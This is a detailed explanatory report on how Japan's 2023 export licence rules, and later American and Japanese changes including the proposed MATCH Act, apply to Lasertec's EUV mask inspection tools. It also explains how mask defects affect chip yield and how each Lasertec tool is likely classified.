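# Lasertec and Japan's 2023 export controls on chipmaking equipment

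## Lasertec's mask inspection tools and Japan's export licences

On 23 July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 more categories of chipmaking equipment. One category covers machines that inspect the masks used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. These machines are the main business of Lasertec, a Yokohama company with roughly a thousand employees that sells nearly all its products to customers abroad.

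### How a flaw in a mask becomes a flaw in a chip

A chipmaker builds up a chip's circuits on a silicon wafer one printed layer at a time. The pattern for each layer sits on a mask, also called a photomask or reticle. Lasertec's *株主通信* (2022), a letter to shareholders, compares the mask to the negative in a film camera. The lithography machine lights the mask, shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a small field of the wafer. It then moves the wafer and exposes the next field, repeating this until the wafer is full.

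A speck on the mask therefore prints again in every field. The fault appears in every chip on the wafer if the mask carries one large chip, or in one chip per field if it carries several copies of a smaller one. The American inspection company KLA warns on its product page *Reticle Qualification* that even one defect can be catastrophic for yield, the share of chips that work. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson recalls in *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem* that early attempts to use step-by-step exposure in production gave yields of zero because of such repeated defects.

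EUV light makes the search for such flaws much harder. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography usually uses 193-nanometre light, which passes through the clear parts of a glass mask. Glass and most other materials absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors in a vacuum, and the mask must be a mirror too. Its maker coats a glass plate with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which together reflect EUV light, and adds an absorbing film on top. This coated plate is called a mask blank. A mask shop then cuts the circuit pattern into the absorbing film.

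A bump in the glass under an EUV mask's layers bends all the layers above it. Even if the absorber pattern is perfect, the light reflected from that spot is slightly out of phase with the light around it, which degrades the image on the wafer. Engineers call this a phase defect. In Lasertec's integrated report, *統合報告書2024* (2024), the engineer Haruhiko Kusunose explains that EUV masks are so sensitive to these defects because reflection changes the length of the light's path several times more than transmission does, and because the wavelength is less than a tenth as long.

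On an EUV mask, light that reflects off a bump one nanometre high travels two nanometres less than the light beside it. That is about 15% of the 13.5-nanometre wavelength, or a phase shift of roughly 53 degrees. On a DUV mask, light passes through the same bump once, and its optical path changes by only about 0.6 nanometres. That is about 0.3% of the 193-nanometre wavelength, or a phase shift of about one degree.

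Given the same numbers, inspection with DUV light can miss the bump. Even at the mirror's surface, the bump shifts the phase of reflected 193-nanometre light by less than four degrees. If it lies deeper, DUV light fades before reaching it, whereas EUV light reaches well down into the layers. Electron beams also have trouble getting through the layers, according to TMTPost's *国产量检测要开始用EUV了*, a Chinese trade article of August 2026. Actinic inspection is appealing because it uses light of the same wavelength as the lithography machine, so a defect that disturbs the light in the machine should also disturb it in the inspection tool.

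Actinic tools, which use EUV light, can also inspect a mask through its EUV pellicle, a thin transparent cover that keeps particles off the patterned face. DUV tools cannot, so a chipmaker without an actinic tool must remove the pellicle or look for the resulting defects on printed wafers.

### The tools, and the light each one uses

Lasertec built what it describes as the world's first automated photomask inspection system in 1976. Its work on EUV masks began with inspecting blanks. In 2002 it released a tool for EUV blanks that used visible light at 488 nanometres, followed in 2006 by one that used DUV light at 266 nanometres. By then the company's engineers had concluded that only EUV light would be sensitive enough for production, and in 2017 they finished the ABICS E120, the first commercial tool to inspect EUV mask blanks at 13.5 nanometres.

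ABICS searches in dark field, which means its detector collects only scattered light, so a good mirror looks black and a defect shows up as a bright point. It then locates the defect precisely. Blanks are expensive and hard to make without flaws, but a mask shop that knows where a defect lies can place the pattern so that absorber covers it, and still use the blank. The newer E320, which Lasertec released in December 2024 (Lasertec, 2024), searches at 40 times magnification and reviews what it finds at 1,500 times. Lasertec designed it for blanks for high-NA lithography, a newer form of EUV lithography that gathers light over a wider angle and so prints finer detail.

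ACTIS inspects the mask once it has its pattern. Lasertec launched the first model, the A150, in September 2019 (Lasertec, 2019). *Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Gondaira, Goonesekera and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the tool can check a pattern for faults. If the mask carries two copies of the same chip, the tool can compare one with the other. If it carries only one, the tool has to compare the mask's image with one computed from the design data. The computed image has none of the roughness of a real mask, which makes small defects easier to pick out.

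Lasertec (2023) announced the A300 that November, designed to inspect high-NA masks. High-NA machines shrink the pattern fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, so the inspection tool needs different resolution in the two directions. The A300 can also inspect masks for current EUV machines. In tests by Todoroki and colleagues, all Lasertec staff, a prototype gave 32% more contrast than the existing model on lines 30 nanometres wide. Its light source, URASHIMA, fires laser pulses at liquid tin and lights a very small spot, because too much light would overheat the pellicle.

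In October 2025, Lasertec released the A200HiT, a mask inspection tool for chip factories rather than mask shops (Lasertec, 2025). Factories check masks on arrival and at intervals during use, and they want these checks to be fast. The A200HiT inspects masks three times as fast as the A150.

MATRICS tools inspect patterned masks with DUV light, but the masks may be for either DUV or EUV lithography. Many of the tools are for DUV lithography, including the recent X712, which uses a 266-nanometre laser and serves old chip generations of 90 to 250 nanometres and above. The X9ULTRA, from 2022, uses a 193-nanometre laser to inspect EUV masks without pellicles for the 3-nanometre generation and beyond.

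SICA is an optical system that inspects silicon carbide wafers, not masks, for defects, and it does not use EUV light. Silicon carbide is used to make power chips for electric cars and industrial equipment.

### Sole supplier of what, exactly?

In its integrated report, Lasertec calls ACTIS the only mask inspection tool with an EUV light source, and Hutcheson's account of the market fits that claim. He writes that KLA had dominated mask inspection for four decades and deliberately chose not to develop the actinic tool that chipmakers wanted. Lasertec developed one and soon had orders booked into the following year.

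The small size of the early market may explain why such a small company was the only one to develop the tool. Kusunose recalls that a large inspection company had withdrawn from EUV research by about the time Lasertec began to turn actinic blank inspection into a product. His colleague Kiwamu Takehisa guesses that it withdrew because the foreseeable demand was about one development machine each for two big glassmakers. Lasertec then had sales of around 10 billion yen a year, so two machines at a billion yen each were worth having.

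Lasertec is the only maker of actinic tools, but KLA also sells equipment for inspecting EUV masks. Its Teron systems, sold to mask shops and chip factories, inspect both EUV and DUV masks. KLA also sells a system for print checks, in which the factory exposes a wafer and looks for a defect that repeats. According to *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024), DUV tools had until then done most EUV mask inspection. The same paper, which describes work with an ACTIS tool, reports that EUV light improves imaging resolution by a factor of 4.7. A factory without ACTIS can therefore still make chips, but it is more likely to miss phase defects and cannot directly inspect a mask through its pellicle.

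Lasertec has a strong competitor in inspection with DUV light. Its president, Tetsuya Sendoda, remembers one foreign company holding a near-monopoly in mask inspection when he joined in 2008, and he says Lasertec's share is now larger than that of its rivals. Mask inspection averaged 72% of Lasertec's sales over fiscal 2022 to 2024, a figure that combines ACTIS and MATRICS. TMTPost describes a group of Chinese start-ups and university teams working on EUV light sources for inspection, most of them still far from a production tool.

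Advanced AI chips depend on mask inspection because chipmakers print their finest layers with EUV light. The largest AI processors also fill most of the exposure field, so a single missed defect in the mask can spoil every processor on the wafer. Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) attributes the growth of the company's market to demand from AI data centres for processors and the fast memory used with them.

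### From the Act to the licence

Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters of certain goods to get permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and Article 25 does the same for technology, meaning know-how. A cabinet order, the Export Trade Control Order, lists the goods in broad terms, and one of its headings is equipment for manufacturing or testing semiconductor devices. A ministerial order, which METI can amend itself, gives the technical specifications. A machine needs a licence under this list only if it falls under a heading in the cabinet order and meets a specification in the ministerial order.

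The relevant heading already existed in 2023. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a law firm's guide for clients by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, explains that METI therefore had to change only its own order, without action by parliament or the cabinet, to raise the number of categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33. METI published its draft on 31 March, took comments for a month, issued the final order on 23 May and brought it into force two months later.

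Equipment on the list can legally be exported only with a licence, according to the introduction to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the METI documents by the American think tank CSIS. The exporter applies to METI, which grants or refuses permission. This holds for every destination, including the United States, though getting permission takes more work for some countries than for others.

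The basic form is the individual licence, for one particular export transaction. An exporter with good internal controls can instead obtain a bulk licence, a standing permission that covers many exports. Three kinds matter here. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive exports to the most trusted countries. A special general bulk licence reaches more countries, but the exporter must run a compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated exports to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing business relationship. Nakagawa and colleagues set out which of them an exporter can use for the new categories:

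| Destination | Equipment, and know-how for using it | Know-how for designing and making it |
|---|---|---|
| Most trusted countries, such as the United States | General or special general bulk licence | Specific bulk licence |
| A further group of countries | Special general bulk licence | Specific bulk licence |
| A more restricted group, such as China | Specific bulk licence | Specific bulk licence |
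| Most restricted group, such as North Korea | No bulk licence | No bulk licence |

Where no bulk licence applies, or METI declines to give one, the exporter must seek an individual licence for each transaction.

The simplified export procedure covers the places that make most of the world's advanced chips. Jiji Press, in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), counted 42 eligible countries and regions, including Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. South Korea moved up to the most trusted group only on 21 July 2023, two days before the new rule took effect, according to Nagasaki University's notice to its researchers, *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

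Jiji reported that exports to China would need individual permission, but according to the lawyers' table, a supplier with an established Chinese customer could in principle hold a specific bulk licence. Either way, a listed Lasertec tool can still go to a Chinese factory if METI approves the export, and Nakagawa and colleagues regard METI's handling of these applications as the crucial matter. A listed tool bound for Taiwan also needs a licence, but a standing permission can cover it.

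## The January 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan's new licence requirement followed nine months later. The Biden administration had consulted its allies but acted alone. American toolmakers immediately lost business in China, while Japanese and Dutch companies could keep selling there.

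### The gap in the American rules

The October rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better, along with the more advanced kinds of memory chip. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson, Washington listed 11 types of equipment that only advanced factories use and required American companies to get a licence to sell them anywhere in China. Officials would apply a "presumption of denial", in practice a ban, to sales to Chinese companies, and would judge sales to foreign-owned factories in China case by case.

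Equipment that also makes older chips needed a US licence only if it was going to an advanced factory. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had both advanced and older factories. An American company could still sell ordinary equipment to SMIC's 28-nanometre factories, but it had little hope of a licence to sell anything, including KLA's mask inspection tools, to those making 14-nanometre chips. Japan had no matching rule to stop Lasertec from supplying those factories.

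CSIS argues that Washington's greater fear was of new competitors. Japanese and Dutch companies had mostly stayed out of the markets that American toolmakers dominated, because entering them would cost billions of dollars in research for a small share of sales. With the Americans shut out of China, a newcomer could have had that large market to itself, and might later have challenged the Americans elsewhere. CSIS estimates that China would need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Japanese or Dutch help. A year or two seems too short to develop products that need so much research.

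Washington also wanted to keep lithography machines from China, but it could not do so by itself because Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99% of the world's supply in 2019. ASML, the Dutch market leader, is the only maker of EUV machines, but Japan's Nikon also sells immersion DUV machines, so a Dutch ban alone would have left Chinese chipmakers with another supplier of DUV machines.

### The talks in Washington

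President Biden hosted Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, on 17 January. Officials from both countries then came to Washington for several days of talks led by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The talks ended on 27 January.

American officials confirmed very little. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said that day that the talks had covered the security of emerging technologies and aid to Ukraine, but would not say whether there was a deal on chip exports (Fortune, 2023). He left it to Japan and the Netherlands to describe the outcome, according to Jiji Press. The clearest acknowledgement came four days later, when Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now" (Alper and Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands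 deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*).

Press reports of the agreement relied on anonymous sources. Bloomberg News' *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the two allies would extend some of the October controls to their own companies, including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The governments planned no announcement and might need months to settle the legal arrangements. Swanson's *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023) also reported an agreement to bar some shipments of the most advanced machinery.

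No government published a text of the understanding. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the three countries still had details to work out. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of retaliation, since China has used trade restrictions to punish other governments.

On 30 January, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of "abusing export controls" and politicising trade, according to TechNode's *China accuses the US of abusing export controls* (2023). She also warned of damage to global supply chains. Before the talks ended, Beijing had accused Washington of seeking to benefit at its allies' expense, as South China Morning Post's *Japan, Netherlands poised to join Biden’s chip crackdown on Beijing* reported.

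### How CSIS inferred the contents

People who knew the terms told CSIS that the allies had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and to stop their companies from filling the gap that American toolmakers had left. CSIS analysts Allen and Benson then had to work out which lithography machines counted as advanced.

The allies settled the easiest cases first. The Dutch government had stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019, so the allies only had to extend the restrictions to Japan and to other kinds of EUV equipment. They could leave out machines using the much older "I-line" light, common by the mid-1980s, because these were of no use for advanced chips. That left three kinds of DUV machine: immersion machines, "dry" machines that use the same 193-nanometre light without water, and older ones that use krypton fluoride lasers.

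Several facts suggested immersion lithography as the threshold for controls. The Chinese company SMEE was already marketing dry and krypton fluoride machines, though they were far worse than its foreign rivals' machines, and export controls are less effective when the buyer has a domestic substitute. In 2021 an American government commission on AI had recommended that the three countries deny China both EUV and immersion machines. It judged that this would limit China's production of chips at 16 nanometres or below, the same threshold that the United States chose for processors in October 2022.

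The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods to license. The list covered EUV lithography machines but not immersion ones, and Russia, also a member, could veto any change. A new EU-wide control would have needed every member state's consent. But Article 4 of the EU's export regulation allows a member state to require licences for unlisted goods that may help to make nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. The American rules emphasised China's use of supercomputers for such work. Allen and Benson took this emphasis partly as a reminder to the Dutch that they could act without a vote in Brussels or in their own parliament.

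CSIS thought the understanding probably also covered components for lithography machines, and that it might cover technical advice, materials and any other equipment that China could not easily replace. Allen and Benson did not name mask inspection, though an EUV mask inspection tool would fit their description of EUV equipment other than the lithography machine.

### Two national rules

Japan acted first. METI published its draft about nine weeks after the talks, and the final order took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and required a licence to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines. CSIS had therefore been roughly right about which machines would be covered, but it was wrong about the legal route. The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU regulation, which allows national controls for reasons of public security.

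Neither rule names China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then Japan's minister for economy, trade and industry, said in March that the licence requirement covered all destinations, was not aimed at any particular country and did not follow the United States. He also expected little effect on Japanese companies.

The text of the order supports the first of these claims, since even exports to the United States need a licence. Much of the press still saw China as the target, according to the introduction to CSIS's translation.

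The claim that Japan had no country in mind is much harder to accept. METI published its draft two months after talks on extending American controls explicitly aimed at China, and an American official had acknowledged a deal. METI also left China out of the simplified procedure that covers most other places where companies make advanced chips. China's commerce ministry condemned the order the day METI issued it, evidently believing that it was aimed at China. Nishimura's denial is weak evidence to the contrary, because a government that feared retaliation would have said the same whether or not it was true.

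The evidence is stronger for the claim that Japan was not simply following the United States. Japan wrote its own list, and its order contains no presumption of denial for Chinese buyers, so METI could still approve sales that Washington would refuse. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Japanese and Dutch companies may also still service equipment already in Chinese factories, even where they could no longer sell it. Japan most likely acted because of the January understanding, with China as the main concern, but did not go as far as Washington had.

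### Later American rules and the MATCH Act

For a while the United States accepted this difference. In December 2024 it claimed authority over many chipmaking tools made abroad with American technology and bound for China, but it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. Japanese toolmakers therefore still answered mainly to METI.

The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, could end that arrangement. According to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, the version introduced in the spring would give Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology.

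The MATCH Act sponsors' complaint is much like the worry of 2022. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts argues in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies, and that China uses front companies to evade controls on particular companies.

A fuller text shows what the bill would ask of Japan. This is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version prepared for committee in April. It has two main demands:

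- **Equipment that China cannot easily replace.** Japan would have to require a licence for sending such "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial, and a licence for servicing it. Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies would be exempt.
- **Advanced Chinese factories.** Japan would have to apply a presumption of denial to practically any equipment going to these factories, and require a licence to service what they already have. ChinaTalk lists the companies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC as targets too, alongside any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

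The April version gives allies 240 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. If Japan missed the deadline, Washington would impose the controls on Japanese exports itself. It could lift them once Japan adopted equivalent rules. The Act would expire after five years.

The April text does not mention mask inspection, but it would probably cover Lasertec's actinic tools. Chokepoint equipment includes any tool for which China has no comparable product in high-volume production, and only Lasertec makes actinic tools. The bill also requires the tool to have some link to American technology, but the link can be very slight. A chip designed or made with American software or equipment could be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American intellectual property.

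The demand concerning advanced factories could affect more of Lasertec's range because it also covers ordinary equipment. For example, a MATRICS tool for inspecting DUV masks would face a presumption of denial if the buyer were one of these factories. Lasertec's engineers would also need a licence to repair a tool there, update its software or train its users.

The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip export bills on 3 December 2026. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act is one of them, that House and Senate leaders had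 already agreed to include it, and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, so the negotiators seem to have kept the shorter period. They also replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission.

The Dutch government is trying to have the measure removed from the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Sjoerdsma planned to seek support from other European trade ministers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* expresses doubt that Washington can align its allies' export controls in this way. Japan and the Netherlands had declined to comment publicly when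 Tom's Hardware wrote about the bill. If the president signed the bill at the end of December with the 150-day deadline intact, Japan would have until about the end of May 2027 to change its rules.

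## The 23 categories and the rule on EUV mask inspection

The 2023 order covers equipment for six stages of chipmaking. Almost half of the 23 categories concern deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film on a wafer or mask, and only one concerns inspection. The table follows METI's summary of the order for the count and *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a guide by CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit centre that advises exporters, for the short descriptions. The five categories in bold cover equipment used only for EUV lithography.

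| Stage | Categories | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that strip residue and copper oxide in a vacuum; tools that remove surface oxides or dirt by a dry process; wet cleaners that alter a wafer's surface before drying it |
| Deposition | 11 | Tools that deposit cobalt and other metals for contacts and wiring; tungsten layers; tungsten or molybdenum on selected areas; ruthenium wiring; atomic layers on a rotating wafer; insulating film in narrow trenches; **the reflective layers of EUV masks**; crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium; carbon films that resist etching; tungsten with very little fluorine; insulator between closely spaced wires |
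| Annealing | 1 | Tools that heat metal wiring in a vacuum to close gaps in it |
| Lithography | 4 | **EUV pellicles**; **equipment for making EUV pellicles**; **tools that coat wafers with EUV resist and develop it**; immersion DUV machines |
| Etching | 3 | Dry etchers for advanced three-dimensional structures; wet etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon; etchers for deep, very narrow holes |
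| Inspection | 1 | **Equipment that inspects EUV masks and mask blanks** |

The 23 categories omit the EUV lithography machine because Japan already required a licence to export it. An older item, reproduced in a CISTEC reference guide, covers machines that print wafers using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The 2023 categories add other things a factory needs to use the machine, such as flawless masks and resist (the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern).

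In its comments on METI's draft, CISTEC saw little point in controlling EUV pellicles, since they are useless without an EUV machine. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy one, so the same objection applies to mask inspection tools. The controls make more sense as a precaution, because if China built its own EUV machine, it would still need good masks and a way to check them.

### One rule with a number, one without

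The immersion category never mentions water. METI's order instead covers machines that print wafers step by step with light of 193 nanometres or longer, if they pass this test:

0.25 × wavelength in nanometres ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens can gather. The formula is a standard estimate of the narrowest line, in nanometres, that a machine can print in a regular pattern. The factor at the front is lower for more demanding processes, and 0.25 is the theoretical limit for a single exposure. Japan's older item uses the same formula with a factor of 0.35, which corresponds to an easier process and gives a larger result.

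| Machine using 193 nm light | Numerical aperture | Factor | Result | Licence needed under that test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 1.35 | 0.25 | 35.7 | Yes |
| Dry | 0.93 | 0.25 | 51.9 | No |
| Immersion | 1.35 | 0.35 | 50.0 | No |

With the new factor, a 193-nanometre machine needs a licence if its aperture is about 1.07 or more. Dry machines fall below this threshold because the aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. With the old factor, the threshold would be about 1.50, which is above the limit of roughly 1.44 in water. The old test therefore could not cover any 193-nanometre water-immersion machine, and changing the factor brought in the whole class.

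The mask inspection category, labeled フ in Article 6, item 17, covers equipment designed to inspect either mask blanks or patterned masks for EUV lithography. It has no formula and no minimum for sensitivity or speed, and it applies regardless of the light the tool uses.

CISTEC found this wording too vague and warned METI that it might cover tools that measure the dimensions, pattern placement or reflectivity of EUV masks. It asked METI to limit the category to tools that detect particles and defects. It also asked for an accuracy threshold, partly with a future international agreement in mind, and for the word "specially" before "designed". It asked how exporters should distinguish tools designed for EUV masks from existing tools for other masks.

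METI granted the first request. Its notice of 23 May 2023 limits the category to equipment that checks masks or blanks for defects, including particles. The final order contains neither an accuracy threshold nor the word "specially", and the notice does not explain how to tell the two kinds of tool apart.

An exporter can check a numerical limit against a data sheet, but a manufacturer can design a machine to fall just outside it. A rule about purpose is harder to avoid and does not go out of date. Lasertec released the ACTIS A300 four months after the order took effect, and the category covered it without amendment. The drawback is that a tool may have more than one purpose.

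### Which Lasertec tools need a licence

Lasertec's product descriptions do not include export classifications, and METI's notice does not list products by name. The classifications below are therefore inferred from the wording of the order and Lasertec's descriptions of what each tool inspects.

| Tool | What it inspects | Covered by the mask inspection category? |
|---|---|---|
| ABICS E120 and E320 | EUV mask blanks | Yes |
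| MAGICS M9750 and M9751 | EUV mask blanks and the plates beneath the coating | Yes |
| ACTIS A150, A200HiT and A300 | Patterned EUV masks | Yes |
| MATRICS X9ULTRA | Patterned EUV masks without pellicles | Yes |
| MATRICS X8ULTRA | Both EUV masks without pellicles and DUV masks | Probably |
| MATRICS X712 | DUV masks for older chips | No |
| SICA88 | Silicon carbide wafers | No |

ABICS and ACTIS are the easy cases under the order. Lasertec's *新製品 EUVマスクブランクス欠陥検査/レビュー装置 ABICSシリーズ「E320」を発表* (2024) describes the E320 as a defect inspection tool for EUV mask blanks, which is almost the order's wording. Lasertec similarly announced the A300 as an inspection system for patterned EUV masks.

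MAGICS is an older family of tools for inspecting mask blanks. According to Lasertec's *新製品 マスクブランクス欠陥検査/レビュー装置 MAGICSシリーズM9750/M9751を発表* (2025), mask blank makers use them to check blanks before shipment, and mask shops use them to check deliveries. Lasertec developed the two newest models for EUV blanks, so exporting them also requires a licence.

The rule covers tools for inspecting EUV masks, regardless of the light they use. The X9ULTRA uses a DUV laser, but Lasertec's 2022 letter to shareholders describes it as a specialised tool for EUV masks, so a customer would not avoid the licence requirement by choosing it over ACTIS.

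It is hard to tell whether the rule covers the X8ULTRA. Lasertec's website describes a tool that inspects both EUV masks without pellicles and ordinary photomasks for the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre generations. The 2022 letter gives the same generations for the X8ULTRA.

The case for requiring a licence is that Lasertec designed this tool to inspect EUV masks, even if it also designed it to inspect other masks. The order does not require EUV inspection to be the tool's only or main purpose. METI also left the word "specially" out of this rule, although CISTEC had asked for it and the same order uses it to define EUV pellicles.

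CISTEC understood several of the EUV categories as covering only equipment dedicated to EUV. It asked METI to confirm that tools for making pellicles or coating resist were exempt if customers also used them for DUV work. The final order contains no such exemption, so the X8ULTRA probably needs a licence.

The category depends on the tool's design, so Lasertec would need permission to send an X8ULTRA even to a Chinese mask shop that makes only DUV masks. It could sell the same customer an X712 without a licence under this category. Another MATRICS model, the X810EX, serves the 20- to 7-nanometre generations. Whether the category covers it is less clear, because chipmakers have used both DUV and EUV lithography at 7 nanometres.

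### Parts, software and know-how

The order also covers parts and accessories for the equipment it lists. Lasertec maintains installed tools and replaces worn components, so a new part for an ACTIS abroad may need its own permission years after the tool arrived.

It is unclear how far the rule extends to ordinary components. CISTEC asked whether it applied only to parts made for listed equipment, and whether a part designed for both listed and unlisted tools was exempt. METI answers neither question in its notice. URASHIMA, the EUV light source in ACTIS, would probably count as a part, but a standard screw or cable probably would not.

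METI amended the rules on software to include programs designed for using the new equipment. It did not need to amend the rules on design and manufacturing know-how, because these already referred to everything in Article 6. Lasertec therefore needs permission to send a foreign supplier the technical drawings required to make an ACTIS.

The stricter licence terms for this know-how make sense if METI worries more about a foreign company learning to make the tools than about a trusted customer using them.

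### An order from China and an order from Taiwan

Suppose a Chinese company that has never dealt with Lasertec orders an ACTIS A150. Lasertec first classifies the tool under the mask inspection category. It cannot use a specific bulk licence for a new customer, so it must apply for an individual licence.

The application goes to METI's headquarters. Regional bureaus handle this equipment only when it is going to the most trusted countries. When trade minister Nishimura presented the draft, he said officials would look for a risk of military use. He said the rule was not an export ban and that METI might approve a sale if it found no such risk, according to CISTEC's guide.

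Lasertec would probably find it hard to make that case for an ACTIS. Nishimura had justified the controls by the risk that armed forces would use advanced chips, and the ACTIS is meant to help make such chips. A Chinese buyer without an EUV machine would also have to explain why it needed to inspect EUV masks. If Lasertec applied to send an X8ULTRA to a maker of DUV masks, it could give a more ordinary commercial reason.

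If METI approved the sale, Lasertec would also need permission for any controlled software or know-how that went with the tool. The same steps would apply to a sale to a South Korean company's factory in China, because the destination determines which licences are available.

If a Taiwanese chipmaker orders the same machine, the simpler bulk licences are available, because Taiwan is one of the 42 places METI made eligible for them. According to CISTEC, METI compiled the list by taking the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Japan and Russia, and adding Taiwan and Singapore.

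Under the 2023 terms, Lasertec could ship the tool to Taiwan without asking METI about that order if it already held a special general bulk licence. Otherwise, it would have to send an individual application to the same headquarters that handled the Chinese order, since Taiwan is not in Japan's most trusted group.

CISTEC welcomed the bulk licences because they would keep the rule from disrupting chip supply chains that include Taiwan and South Korea. It also preferred Japan's list of equipment to the American rules, which depend on the buyer's factory, because a list is clearer and less work for exporters.

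### The American item came later

Japan controlled EUV mask inspection tools as a category before the United States did. CISTEC notes that the only chipmaking equipment the United States added to its control list in October 2022 was for deposition.

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department revised its 2022 rules (Baker McKenzie, *米国商務省産業安全保障局（BIS）が、中国及びその他懸念国に対する先端コンピュータ、半導体装置、及びスーパーコンピュータを最終用途とする輸出管理の強化を公表*, 2023). The revision added an item for equipment that inspects EUV mask blanks and patterned EUV masks. Japan's category had been in force for nearly three months by then.

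The two items cover much the same tools, but the American one applies to China and other countries of concern, while the Japanese one applies everywhere. An American company therefore needs no licence under the American item to send such a tool to Taiwan, whereas Lasertec needs at least a bulk licence.

### Japan's amendments since 2023

METI has amended its controls on chipmaking equipment twice since 2023, but it has not changed the mask inspection category.

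The first amendment took effect on 8 September 2024. METI said it had revised thresholds in light of other countries' controls, to create a level playing field. The amendment changed seven of the 23 categories, including the one for immersion machines. These now need a licence under that category only if they can also align a new pattern with an existing one to within 2.4 nanometres.

CISTEC had asked for an alignment limit of this kind in 2023. It had also complained that one cleaning category might cover unrelated equipment, such as machines that cut wafers into chips, and METI now restricted that category to equipment for cleaning and removal. But METI still set no accuracy threshold for mask inspection. The amendment also added scanning electron microscopes that photograph chips in enough detail to reconstruct their design.

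The second amendment took effect on 28 May 2025 and added wafer inspection. According to METI's presentation, the new category covers equipment that looks for defects on patterned wafers. The equipment must accept wafers at least 300 millimetres across and be designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. It must also have one of the following:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres
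- an electron beam that can resolve details of 1.65 nanometres or finer
- a cold field emission electron source, which produces a very fine beam
- two or more electron beam sources.

This time Japan followed the United States, which had added a wafer inspection item in December 2024. CISTEC prints the American text for comparison. The numerical limits are the same, but CISTEC cautions that the two items may not match exactly.

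The new category should not affect the Lasertec tools in the table. Of those tools, only SICA inspects wafers, and silicon carbide wafers are usually 150 or 200 millimetres across.

The May 2025 amendment also added EUV masks themselves, tools that measure how well a wafer's layers line up, and equipment for upgrading immersion machines. Without the upgrade category, a company could freely export a machine too inaccurate to be controlled under the 2.4-nanometre limit and improve it after delivery.

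A METI notice of April 2025 might affect Lasertec's shipments to Taiwan. It moved some goods and know-how from the general and special general bulk licences to the specific bulk licence, and let exporters use the old terms until 28 November 2025. If EUV mask inspection tools were among those goods, Lasertec would now need a specific bulk licence for each regular Taiwanese customer, or an individual licence for each order.

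METI's most recent revision of the control list, in force since 14 February 2026, made no changes to chipmaking equipment.

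## What happened to Lasertec's sales

Trade minister Nishimura expected the rule to have little effect on Japanese companies. Lasertec's sales rose 40% in the rule's first year and 18% in its second. That growth fits his forecast but does not prove it, because Lasertec could have lost Chinese business while selling more elsewhere.

### What Lasertec told investors in 2023

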